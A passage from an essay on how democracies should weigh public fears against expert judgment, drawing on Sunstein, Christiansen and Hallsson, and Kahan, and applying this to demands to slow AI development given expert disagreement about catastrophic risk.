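Sunstein's alternative has its own problem because it requires experts to put a price on risk. They often look at how much extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs, or ask what people would spend to avoid a danger. Some people refuse to name a price or give an absurd one, because they reject the idea of buying and selling safety. Analysts usually discard these answers, so the values behind them are lost. Christiansen and Hallsson conclude that governments will act on some false beliefs if they follow public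 fears, and will neglect some of the public's values if they leave decisions to experts.

A demand to slow AI down mixes facts and values in the same way. Two people may agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5% but disagree about whether the benefits of AI justify the risk. Better information can't settle that disagreement, and a democracy should count both views. If one of them thinks the chance is 50% and the other 0.1%, their dispute is at least partly about evidence, and neither estimate should be given weight merely because it fits someone's worldview.

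Christiansen and Hallsson's argument depends on broad agreement among experts. Experts do broadly agree about many chemicals, but the 2023 survey of AI researchers showed that they don't about AI catastrophe. Christiansen and Hallsson accept that when the evidence allows several answers, experts have no special authority to choose between them and public views may play some role. Governments therefore have more reason to consider public fear of AI catastrophe than fear of a food additive that nearly every toxicologist thinks is safe.

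They see structured deliberation as the most promising way out of the dilemma. People with opposing worldviews hear the evidence and discuss it before saying what they want. Studies of such discussions have found that participants come to agree more about the facts. The preferences they hold afterward are better evidence of their values than a poll about their fears.

Kahan also recommends presenting a policy so that every group can see its own values in it. In one of his experiments, people who value hierarchy and free markets took evidence of climate change more seriously after reading about geoengineering, a technological remedy that doesn't restrict business. But governments can use the same technique to win consent without giving anything up. French law once allowed abortion only in an "emergency", which reassured conservatives, but each woman declared the emergency herself and officials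 could not question her. An AI law could reassure worried voters in the same way, by requiring companies to assess catastrophic risks but letting them decide what counts as one.
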